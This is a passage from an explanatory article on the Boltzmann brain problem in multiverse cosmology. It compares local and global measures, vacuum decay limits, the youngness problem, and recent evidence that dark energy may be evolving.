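If the worldline starts in A, it must enter B. From there it has a 1% chance of returning to A, and if it does, it enters B again. The expected number of entries into B is therefore 1 + 0.01 + 0.0001 + ..., or about 1.01. For A the expected number is about 0.01, since the start doesn't count as an entry, and for Z it is exactly 1. If the worldline starts in B instead, it usually goes straight to Z, and it enters A and B an average of about 0.01 times each.

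| Starting vacuum | Probability of A | Probability of B | Probability of Z |
|---|---|---|---|
| A | 0.5% | 50% | 49.5% |
| B | 1% | 1% | 98% |

Suppose that only A and B can contain observers and that they have equal weights. An observer is 100 times as likely to live in B as in A if the worldline started in A, but equally likely to live in either if it started in B. The starting point would not affect these probabilities if there were no terminal vacua, because the worldline would keep moving between vacua forever. But Bousso holds that the string landscape has terminal vacua.

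Bousso weighted each vacuum by the increase in entropy inside the causal diamond, as a stand-in for a count of observers. He wanted to avoid guessing what life requires in a vacuum with unfamiliar particles, and observers of any kind need usable energy, which produces entropy when used. This weighting favours vacua with a small vacuum energy, because their causal diamonds are larger and can hold more entropy.

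The rule ignores how long the worldline stays in each vacuum. Bousso expected observers to arise fairly soon after a bubble forms, so a longer stay would not add any. But it does if the vacuum lasts long enough to make Boltzmann brains. The condition that the vacuum must decay before they form fills this gap in the original rule. Bousso and Freivogel credit the physicist Tom Banks with persuading them that Boltzmann brains could be a problem even in a landscape with terminal vacua.

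### Where the worldline starts

In *Sinks in the Landscape, Boltzmann Brains, and the Cosmological Constant Problem*, Linde obtained the same probabilities from standard equations for how vacua decay, without using holography, the ideas about horizons and information that Bousso had taken from black-hole physics. This makes the rule less exotic, but it also means that the rule's success would not be evidence for the black-hole analogy.

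Linde then added Boltzmann brains to a landscape with a high vacuum, a low vacuum and a "sink", his word for a terminal vacuum. Each new bubble of the low vacuum goes through a big bang. Let Γ_B be the rate at which the low vacuum makes brains, Γ_sink the rate at which it falls into the sink, and Γ_up the rate at which it jumps to the high vacuum. If the worldline starts in the high vacuum, the number of brains per big bang is

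Γ_B / (Γ_sink + Γ_up).

A fast enough decay into the sink makes this as small as one likes. If the worldline starts in the low vacuum, the ratio is instead

Γ_B / Γ_up.

The sink no longer helps, because this worldline begins in empty space and has no big bang until it has jumped to a higher-energy vacuum and decayed again. Linde estimates the suppression of such jumps from a vacuum like ours at around 10 to the power −10¹²⁰, and takes 10 to the power −10⁵⁰ as a typical rate for Boltzmann brains. At these rates, brains vastly outnumber ordinary observers, however fast the vacuum decays. Most worldlines that start in a low-energy vacuum fall into the sink without ever containing an observer, but almost all the observers on the others are brains.

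The outcome therefore depends on how the universe began, which cosmologists have debated since the 1980s. James Hartle and Stephen Hawking's proposal strongly favours a start in the lowest vacuum, which leads to Boltzmann brains. The rival "tunnelling" proposal favours the highest vacuum, which makes ordinary observers likelier but does not guarantee them. Linde adds that a small universe with a finite, flat space could begin about as easily in almost any vacuum.

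Bousso regards initial conditions as a separate theoretical problem, and argues that we have no grounds for demanding in advance that the probabilities be independent of the starting point. Linde agrees that the dependence doesn't disqualify the local approach. De Simone and colleagues find it unattractive, because the later state of eternal inflation otherwise doesn't depend on how it started. Bousso's argument is a reasonable defence of the rule, but it leaves the local solution incomplete. Even if every vacuum decays in time, a theory of initial conditions must also show that the universe probably didn't start in a low vacuum.

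### Do vacua decay fast enough?

Bousso and Freivogel thought it plausible that all the relevant vacua decay in time. A small vacuum energy requires many large contributions that happen to cancel almost exactly. Each contribution adds possible ways for the vacuum to decay, and it would be surprising if all of them were slow.

To test this, Freivogel and Lippert needed a rough estimate, applicable to many vacua, of how long Boltzmann brains take to form. In the vacua most favourable to brains, the exponent of this time is about the number of particles in the smallest possible observer. A person has about 10³⁰ particles, a planet with a civilisation has about 10⁵⁰, and an efficient design might need far fewer than a person. After allowing for vacua that make brains less efficiently, they required every vacuum to decay within exp(10⁴⁰) Hubble times, where the 40 is uncertain by 20.

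They compared this limit with a well-known recipe for de Sitter vacua in string theory, called KKLT after Kachru, Kallosh, Linde and Trivedi. The recipe seemed a good place to look for a counterexample because it can produce vacua that break supersymmetry only very slightly. Supersymmetry makes a vacuum stable, so one might expect these vacua to last almost for ever. But the feature of the extra dimensions that makes the breaking slight also makes the wall of a decay bubble lighter, so bubbles form more easily. The two effects cancel, and the lifetime levels off below about exp(10²²) Hubble times.

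That is far below the central estimate of exp(10⁴⁰), but above the lower end of the range, exp(10²⁰). The result depends on the Euler number, a measure of how complicated the shape of the extra dimensions is. Freivogel and Lippert assumed that it never exceeds 2 million, about the largest value known. The exponent grows as the fifth power of the Euler number, so a limit ten times higher would raise the exponent from 10²² to 10²⁷. They also warned that the recipe is barely under mathematical control and that other ways of breaking supersymmetry might give much longer lifetimes.

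What counts as a brain matters here too. De Simone and colleagues consider any device that can store 10¹⁶ bits, their estimate for a human brain. At the theoretical limit of information storage, such a device could form within about exp(10¹⁶) Hubble times, and the longest-lived KKLT vacua would not decay soon enough to prevent it. But they doubt that more than a few vacua, if any, allow devices so close to the limit. Our own vacuum looks safer. De Simone and colleagues estimate that if the partner particles predicted by supersymmetry weigh about a thousand times as much as a proton, our vacuum lasts at most about exp(10⁶⁰) Hubble times, which is short enough to prevent any brain heavier than about a microgram from forming.

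Freivogel and Kleban (2016), in *Vacua Morghulis*, conjecture that every de Sitter vacuum in string theory decays much faster than its recurrence time. They acknowledge that this would not be enough to avoid Boltzmann brains. A lifetime of exp(10¹⁰⁰) Hubble times is far shorter than our recurrence time of exp(10¹²³), but far longer than the expected wait for a 1 kg Boltzmann brain to form. One of their two main arguments is that vacua must decay quickly because we are not Boltzmann brains, so it can't serve as independent evidence of fast decay. The other extends a conjecture about black holes, according to which gravity is always the weakest force.

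A much stricter limit comes from Bedroya and Vafa (2019), in *Trans-Planckian Censorship and the Swampland*. Quantum fluctuations smaller than the Planck length, about 10⁻³⁵ metres, lie beyond the reach of present theories. If space expands for long enough, it stretches them until they are larger than the horizon, where they become fixed, classical features. Bedroya and Vafa conjecture that a consistent theory of quantum gravity never lets this happen. A de Sitter vacuum must then end within a time

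T ≤ (1/H) ln(M/H),

where M is the Planck mass, the natural mass scale of quantum gravity. For our vacuum the logarithm is about 139, which gives a limit of roughly 2.2 trillion years.

If the conjecture is right, no vacuum lasts nearly long enough to make a brain, and the local picture passes its test easily. The paradox remains in the global count if 139 Hubble times is only an average lifetime, because our vacuum then forms far fewer than three bubbles per Hubble volume per Hubble time and so still inflates eternally. It goes away only if the limit applies strictly to every region, since then no vacuum inflates for ever.

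Dine and Yu (2021), in *Comments on the Transplanckian Censorship Conjecture*, doubt that tunnelling could enforce such a limit. In the models they studied, lifetimes are typically enormous, and there is often some chance that a system never leaves its original state. They argue that if the conjecture is true, something other than tunnelling must end accelerated expansion early.

### If dark energy is changing

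Page's argument about our own vacuum assumes that its energy is constant, and astronomers have begun to question this. In March 2025, the Dark Energy Spectroscopic Instrument (DESI) produced a map of nearly 15 million galaxies and quasars. Combined with other measurements, the map suggested that dark energy, which drives the universe's accelerating expansion, is weakening. According to Space Daily's *In March 2025, DESI used nearly 15 million galaxies and quasars* (2026), the signal depends on combining data sets, and a 2026 result has shifted part of the evidence back towards constant dark energy.

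A catalogue of almost 3,000 exploding stars also suggests that dark energy varies, Lea (2026) reported in September in *Scientists study 3,000 supernovas and discover that dark energy may be evolving*. In November, Catherine Heymans, the Astronomer Royal for Scotland, told Schilling (2026, *Dark energy could be fading*) that the evidence for unexpected expansion was very convincing. Schilling describes an eventual collapse of the universe as a remote possibility. The expansion is still accelerating, and whether dark energy is constant remains unsettled.

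If dark energy fades to a smaller positive value and stays there, our universe still becomes de Sitter space, but colder and with a larger horizon. At a quarter of the present value, the horizon would be twice as wide, and the exponent for a 1 kg brain would double to about 6 × 10⁶⁹. The local limit on our vacuum's lifetime would be looser, but a comoving volume would still produce brains forever.

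If dark energy instead falls to zero or below, our universe never settles into de Sitter space, and Page's reason for expecting it to decay within about 20 billion years no longer applies. Bousso and Freivogel's paradox would still arise, because it doesn't depend on our own vacuum.

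## Global measures that avoid the paradox

Bousso and Freivogel suspected that almost all observers would be Boltzmann brains under any global measure. Within a month, Linde described a measure for which this is not true.

### Counting by the clock

Linde counts everything that happens in the multiverse before a late cutoff, measured in proper time, which is the time shown by a clock carried along each worldline. Some vacua expand far faster than others in proper time.

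Take a low-energy vacuum like ours, with Hubble rate H₁, and a high-energy vacuum with a much larger rate H₂. Left to itself, the low vacuum would grow in volume as exp(3H₁t). But the high vacuum grows as exp(3H₂t) and keeps decaying into the low one, and this supply soon exceeds anything the low vacuum gains from its own expansion. Both volumes end up growing at the faster rate. If V₂ is the volume of the high vacuum and Γ₂₁ the rate at which it decays into the low one, the volume of the low vacuum settles at

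V₁ = V₂Γ₂₁ / 3(H₂ − H₁).

Each new piece of the low vacuum goes through a big bang, so ordinary observers arise in proportion to V₂Γ₂₁. Boltzmann brains arise in proportion to V₁Γ_B, where Γ_B is the rate at which the low vacuum makes them. The ratio of brains to ordinary observers is therefore

Γ_B / 3(H₂ − H₁).

Linde takes Γ_B to be about 10 to the power −10⁵⁰. In Planck units a Hubble rate lies between 10⁻⁶⁰ and 1, so dividing Γ_B by it changes the exponent by at most 60, and the ratio is also about 10 to the power −10⁵⁰.

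Brains are rare in this count because almost all of the low vacuum is very young. In Guth's toy model, about half of the pocket universes in any sample formed in the latest time interval. Here that interval is roughly 1/H₂, which may be close to the shortest physically meaningful time, so newly formed bubbles vastly outnumber those old enough to have made a brain. The result doesn't depend on how fast vacua decay or where the universe began, both of which matter in the local picture.

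Linde also considered clocks that run partly on time and partly on expansion. Boltzmann brains are negligible for all of them except in the limit where the clock measures almost nothing but expansion. The suspicion that every global measure fails was therefore wrong as far as Boltzmann brains are concerned.

### Too young to be us

The rapid growth that leaves no time for Boltzmann brains to form also leaves almost no time for observers like us. Bousso and colleagues compared bubbles of our own vacuum that are 13.7 billion years old at the cutoff with those that are 13 billion years old. During the extra 700 million years, the fastest-inflating vacuum keeps growing and producing new bubbles. If it expands at the Planck rate, the younger bubbles outnumber the older ones by a factor of about exp(10⁶⁰). Even a one-minute age difference gives a factor of roughly exp(10⁴⁵). Younger bubbles may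 each contain fewer observers, but that difference is far too small to offset these factors.

This is the youngness problem, which cosmologists had known about since the 1990s. Bousso and colleagues expressed it as a prediction for the temperature of the background radiation. If no observers exist until a universe is 10 billion years old, almost all of them live very close to that limit and see radiation at 3.3 kelvin, give or take about one part in 100,000, whereas we see 2.7 kelvin. Without the limit the prediction is worse, because most observers then form through rare fluctuations in the hot, dense early universe. Linde's measure therefore replaces one kind of freak observer with another, which Bousso and colleagues call "Boltzmann babies".

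Linde had suggested a repair, which was to compare observations only after correcting for how long each takes to produce. The difficulty is to say exactly how long that is. Bousso and colleagues tried four definitions:

- The delay could be the time a universe takes, on average, to cool to the observed temperature. This overcorrects. Unusually cold spots in a young universe get credit for a wait that never happened, so the predicted temperature falls to the lowest possible value.
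- It could be the expected time until the first observation of that kind. The probabilities then fail to add up, because "spin up or spin down" has a shorter delay than either result alone.
- It could be the time at which observations of that kind begin to multiply at the steady late rate. This leaves the predictions for temperature unchanged.
- Finally, one could count every observation in a bubble as soon as the relevant part of the bubble's wall forms. This does remove the bias towards youth, but a bubble of de Sitter space goes on making brains for ever, and all of them now count.

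A global measure must discount the distant future enough that Boltzmann brains don't outnumber ordinary observers, but not so heavily that a universe as old as ours, at 13.7 billion years, becomes extremely improbable. De Simone and colleagues report that the stationary measure, a later version of Linde's proposal, does both. But it still has the problem that Feldstein, Hall and Watari found, because it predicts that the density variations from which galaxies grow should be extremely weak or extremely strong.

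### Subtracting the fluctuations

Later in November 2006, Vilenkin's *Freak observers and the measure of the multiverse* defended the pocket-based measure that Bousso and Freivogel had attacked. Vilenkin conceded their main point, that the original version had ignored Boltzmann brains and gives "meaningless infinite answers" once they are included, but he thought this called for a clarification.

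Vilenkin proposed that f, the measure's count of observers per comoving volume, should leave out the constant rate at which empty de Sitter space makes observers. If n(τ) is the rate at which observers arise at time τ after the bubble forms, and n_eq is the constant rate to which it settles, then f should use

n(τ) − n_eq.

Once the stars have burnt out, this difference falls to zero and f is finite. A few Boltzmann brains still count, because changing fields and leftover heat may make them slightly more common early in a bubble's life, but ordinary observers easily outnumber them.

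Vilenkin pointed out that simply excluding observers made by fluctuations would not have worked, because galaxies, and so indirectly we, also grew from quantum fluctuations. He justifies the subtraction by treating a bubble and a Boltzmann brain as the same sort of event, since both appear at random, at a constant rate, in a vacuum in equilibrium. Such events belong in p, the factor for how common each type of bubble is, while f should weight each event by the number of observers who arise from it. An isolated brain gets a weight of 1, which is zero by comparison with the infinite weight of a bubble that can support life, because such a bubble contains infinitely many observers.

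This subtraction has some logic, but it relies on the kind of infinity that the measure was meant to regulate. The measure compares bubbles by taking a finite sample from each, yet the brains drop out of the count only when they are compared with the whole infinite bubble. The subtraction also classifies observers by their origin, which they cannot check, and the typicality assumption gives no reason to exclude a brain with your memories from the observers you might be.

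The change seemed ad hoc to Bousso and colleagues. Vilenkin may not have been satisfied with it for long either. He, De Simone and four colleagues wrote in their 2008 paper that the pocket-based measure "seems to suffer from the Boltzmann brain problem".

### Counting by expansion

That paper, which Linde also co-wrote, instead supports the scale-factor cutoff, which measures time by how much space has expanded. One imagines dust spread evenly through an initial region and carried along as space grows. The count along each worldline stops when the dust there thins to a chosen density, which is then taken towards zero. In every vacuum, distances grow by a factor of e in one unit of scale-factor time, whether this takes 16 billion years or a tiny fraction of a second.

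No vacuum now grows faster than the others, so the youngness problem almost disappears. Our universe has expanded by only about 5% in each direction over the past 700 million years, which increased its volume by about 16%. The number of new bubbles grows with volume, so bubbles that reach an age of 13 billion years before the cutoff outnumber those that reach 13.7 billion by about 16%, instead of by a factor of exp(10⁶⁰).

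De Simone and colleagues first studied Boltzmann brains in a chain of three vacua. A high-energy false vacuum decays into ours, and ours decays into a terminal vacuum. Let κ_F be the fraction of the false vacuum that decays per Hubble time, κ_I the same fraction for our vacuum, and κ_BB the number of brains that form in our vacuum per Hubble volume per Hubble time.

Suppose first that the false vacuum decays more slowly, with κ_F at 1% and κ_I at 11%. The volume of our vacuum then settles at a fixed share of the false vacuum's volume, κ_F/(κ_I − κ_F), which here is one tenth. In each Hubble time, new bubbles replace about a tenth of our vacuum and bring new big bangs with them. The ratio of brains to ordinary observers is roughly

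κ_BB / (κ_I − κ_F) ≈ κ_BB / κ_I.

The ratio of Boltzmann brains to ordinary observers is small if our vacuum decays faster than it makes Boltzmann brains, which is essentially the condition Bousso and Freivogel had found for the causal diamond. The number of ordinary observers produced by each big bang doesn't matter here because De Simone and colleagues ignore any factor smaller than about exp(10¹⁴).

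Now suppose that our vacuum decays more slowly than the false vacuum. The false vacuum dwindles relative to ours and nothing replaces it. New big bangs become ever rarer, while the large old pockets of our vacuum continue to inflate and make brains. The ratio grows as

(κ_BB / κ_F) exp[(κ_F − κ_I)t],

which has no limit. This is the paradox again, and it would be the usual case, because low-energy vacua typically decay more slowly than high-energy ones.

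The chain leaves out upward jumps. If our vacuum can jump back to the false vacuum, the ratio of Boltzmann brains to ordinary observers becomes finite, but it is still enormous because such jumps are so rare.

A larger landscape changes the answer. At late times the longest-lived vacuum fills nearly all of the inflating volume, and it is probably not ours. Every so often, part of it jumps up to a high-energy vacuum, which then decays through a series of others. This keeps the false vacuum supplied, so the volumes of all the inflating vacua grow in step. The ratio for our vacuum is again κ_BB/κ_I, even if it decays more slowly than the false vacuum. De Simone and colleagues conclude that two conditions are enough, given some plausible assumptions about the landscape:

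1. Every vacuum that can make brains must decay faster than it makes them.
2. The longest-lived vacuum must make brains more slowly than it jumps upwards.

The second condition is much harder to meet. Upward jumps occur at a rate of about exp(−S), where S is the entropy of the vacuum's horizon. For our vacuum S is about 10¹²², and De Simone and colleagues think that S could be similar or larger for the longest-lived vacuum. A 1 kg brain forms in our vacuum at a rate of about exp(−3 × 10⁶⁹), which is vastly higher than the rate of upward jumps. In practice, then, the longest-lived vacuum must be unable to make brains at all. It wouldn't help if ordinary observers could live there too, because that vacuum's volume is huge only because it decays slowly, and very few new big bangs occur in it.

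### Why the two approaches agree

Bousso, Freivogel and Yang (2008) independently reached nearly the same conditions in *Properties of the scale factor measure*, which appeared at the same time. They noticed that wherever space is expanding, the scale-factor cutoff is equivalent to a local count of the observations inside a thin tube of fixed width around a single worldline that starts in the longest-lived vacuum. The causal diamond measure also follows one worldline, but it counts everything out to the horizon.

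The volume inside the horizon varies from vacuum to vacuum by factors such as 10¹⁸⁰. These factors are negligible compared with numbers like exp(10⁶⁹), so for Boltzmann brains the two measures differ only in where the worldline starts. The second condition above follows from the starting point that the scale-factor cutoff fixes, which the causal diamond leaves open.

Bousso and colleagues expected the longest-lived vacuum to satisfy this condition. Brains need complicated chemistry, or something like it, and most vacua probably lack it. A vacuum's lifetime depends on physics at very high energies, which has little to do with the particles available for building things. This expectation is reasonable, but nobody had derived it from string theory, and the problem of the brains would return if the longest-lived vacuum failed the condition.

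They did, however, find another problem with the scale-factor cutoff. Where matter collapses to form a galaxy, worldlines stop moving apart, and a clock that measures time by local expansion stops or even runs backwards. Guth, Vilenkin and others had proposed a rule for such regions that counts everyone who ever lives in a galaxy as though they had lived when its first clumps of matter formed. The measure therefore doesn't account for how thinly a large vacuum energy would have spread the galaxies by the time observers evolved, so it favours a vacuum energy up to 5,000 times the one we observe. If the initial density variations can also differ between vacua, a universe with variations three times as strong and a vacuum energy 27 times as large is 729 times as likely as ours.

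An earlier calculation by the measure's supporters had matched the observed value well, but it ignored the fact that worldlines begin to converge where matter collapses. De Simone and colleagues list several other ways to define the clock, and say that none of the alternatives that average over larger regions looks more plausible than the others. The choice hardly affects the number of Boltzmann brains, though it clearly matters for other predictions.

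### A global twin for the causal patch

In 2009 Bousso found a global measure that matches his own local one much more closely. Bousso (2009), in *Complementarity in the Multiverse*, assigns each event a "light-cone time", which depends on how much of the future the event can still influence. Imagine a million worldlines leaving an initial region. A signal sent from an early event might reach 10,000 of them, while one sent from a much later event might reach only 50, because expansion has carried the rest out of range. If ε is the fraction that can be reached, the light-cone time is

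t = −⅓ log ε.

The global measure counts all events up to some value of t and then lets t go to infinity.

Bousso and Yang (2009) proved in *Global-Local Duality in Eternal Inflation* that this measure gives the same probabilities as the causal patch, which is everything that can send a signal to a given worldline. The proof rests mainly on this definition, which implies that an event whose signals reach 50 of the million worldlines lies in exactly 50 of the million patches.

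Averaging over patches thus gives each event a weight of ε, whereas the global count gives every event before the cutoff a weight of 1. Later events have a smaller ε, so the two methods would normally disagree. But at late times in eternal inflation, the numbers of all kinds of event grow at the same rate, so their proportions stay constant. Giving later events less weight then reduces the total for every kind by the same factor, and the ratios do not change. The two measures agree exactly if the patches start from this late-time mixture, which consists almost entirely of the longest-lived vacuum. Bousso's first argument covered only smooth, expanding regions, but his proof with Yang needs no assumption beyond eternal inflation.

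The finding that a global count can give the same probabilities as the local picture undermines the conclusion of the 2006 paper more than Linde's counterexample did, because Bousso and Freivogel had offered the local picture as the solution to a problem in the global one. Bousso later described the two pictures as complementary. The failure in 2006 came from following each comoving volume into the infinite future before comparing it with others.

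The duality also bears on the problem Linde had found with the local remedy, whose predictions depend on where the worldline starts. *New Local Duals in Eternal Inflation* (2012) makes clear that a local measure reproduces its global partner only from one particular set of starting conditions. Accepting those conditions settles where the worldline starts, but that is probably in a low-energy vacuum, the case that worried Linde. The causal patch also requires that the longest-lived vacuum produce no Boltzmann brains.

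Bousso and Yang showed that two measures are equal, but noted that they had not shown either to be correct. Both break down in a vacuum of exactly zero energy. Signals from any event there eventually reach every worldline in the bubble, so all of its events have the same light-cone time and the cutoff includes the whole infinite bubble at once. If such a bubble contains any observers, the count is infinite again. Bousso suggested that these bubbles may contain no observers, or that the definition needs changing for these regions.

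By 2011, Freivogel thought that two proposals were still compatible with observation. Each pairs a global cutoff with a local one: the light-cone cutoff with the causal patch, and the scale-factor cutoff with a thin tube. In both, Boltzmann brains don't outnumber ordinary observers if the vacua decay soon enough.

### Does time end at the cutoff?

Cutoffs have a stranger drawback, which Bousso, Freivogel, Stefan Leichenauer and Vladimir Rosenhaus described in *Eternal inflation predicts that time will end* (2010). A thought experiment by Guth and Vitaly Vanchurin illustrates it. Someone tosses a fair coin, and you go to sleep. You wake after a minute if it lands heads, or after one Hubble time, about 16 billion years, if it lands tails. Before you fall asleep, the chance of a long sleep is one half.

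Suppose many people throughout the multiverse do this, and we count those who wake before the scale-factor cutoff. In one Hubble time, the volume of space grows by a factor of e³, or about 20, and the number of people taking part grows by the same factor. Wherever the cutoff is set, long sleepers who wake before it must have gone to bed at least a Hubble time before the cutoff, when there were at most a twentieth as many people, so short sleepers outnumber long sleepers by about 20 to 1 among those who wake. When you wake, you should therefore be about 95% sure that you slept for a minute, even though the coin was fair and you have learnt only that you are awake.

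Bousso and his co-authors argued that the odds can change in this way only if some sleepers never wake. About 95% of the long sleepers reach the cutoff before waking. If the probabilities are right, the cutoff must be a real event at which time ends for them. The same reasoning applies to us. Bousso and his co-authors calculated that, under the most successful measures, our galaxy is likely to reach the cutoff within the next five billion years.

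Guth and Vanchurin replied in *Eternal Inflation, Global Time Cutoff Measures, and a Probability Paradox* (2011) that time can go on forever. They start with the infinite multiverse, in which everyone wakes up, and use the cutoff only to define ratios between infinite numbers. In their account, nothing happens to anyone who reaches the cutoff. The odds shift because the population is growing, so few of the people in any sample of those waking up went to sleep long ago.

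Their reply avoids an absurd prediction, but it gives up the assumption, which most people take for granted, that an observation can't change the odds if it rules nothing out. If every sleeper wakes, waking rules nothing out, yet it changes the odds on a fair coin from even to 20 to 1.
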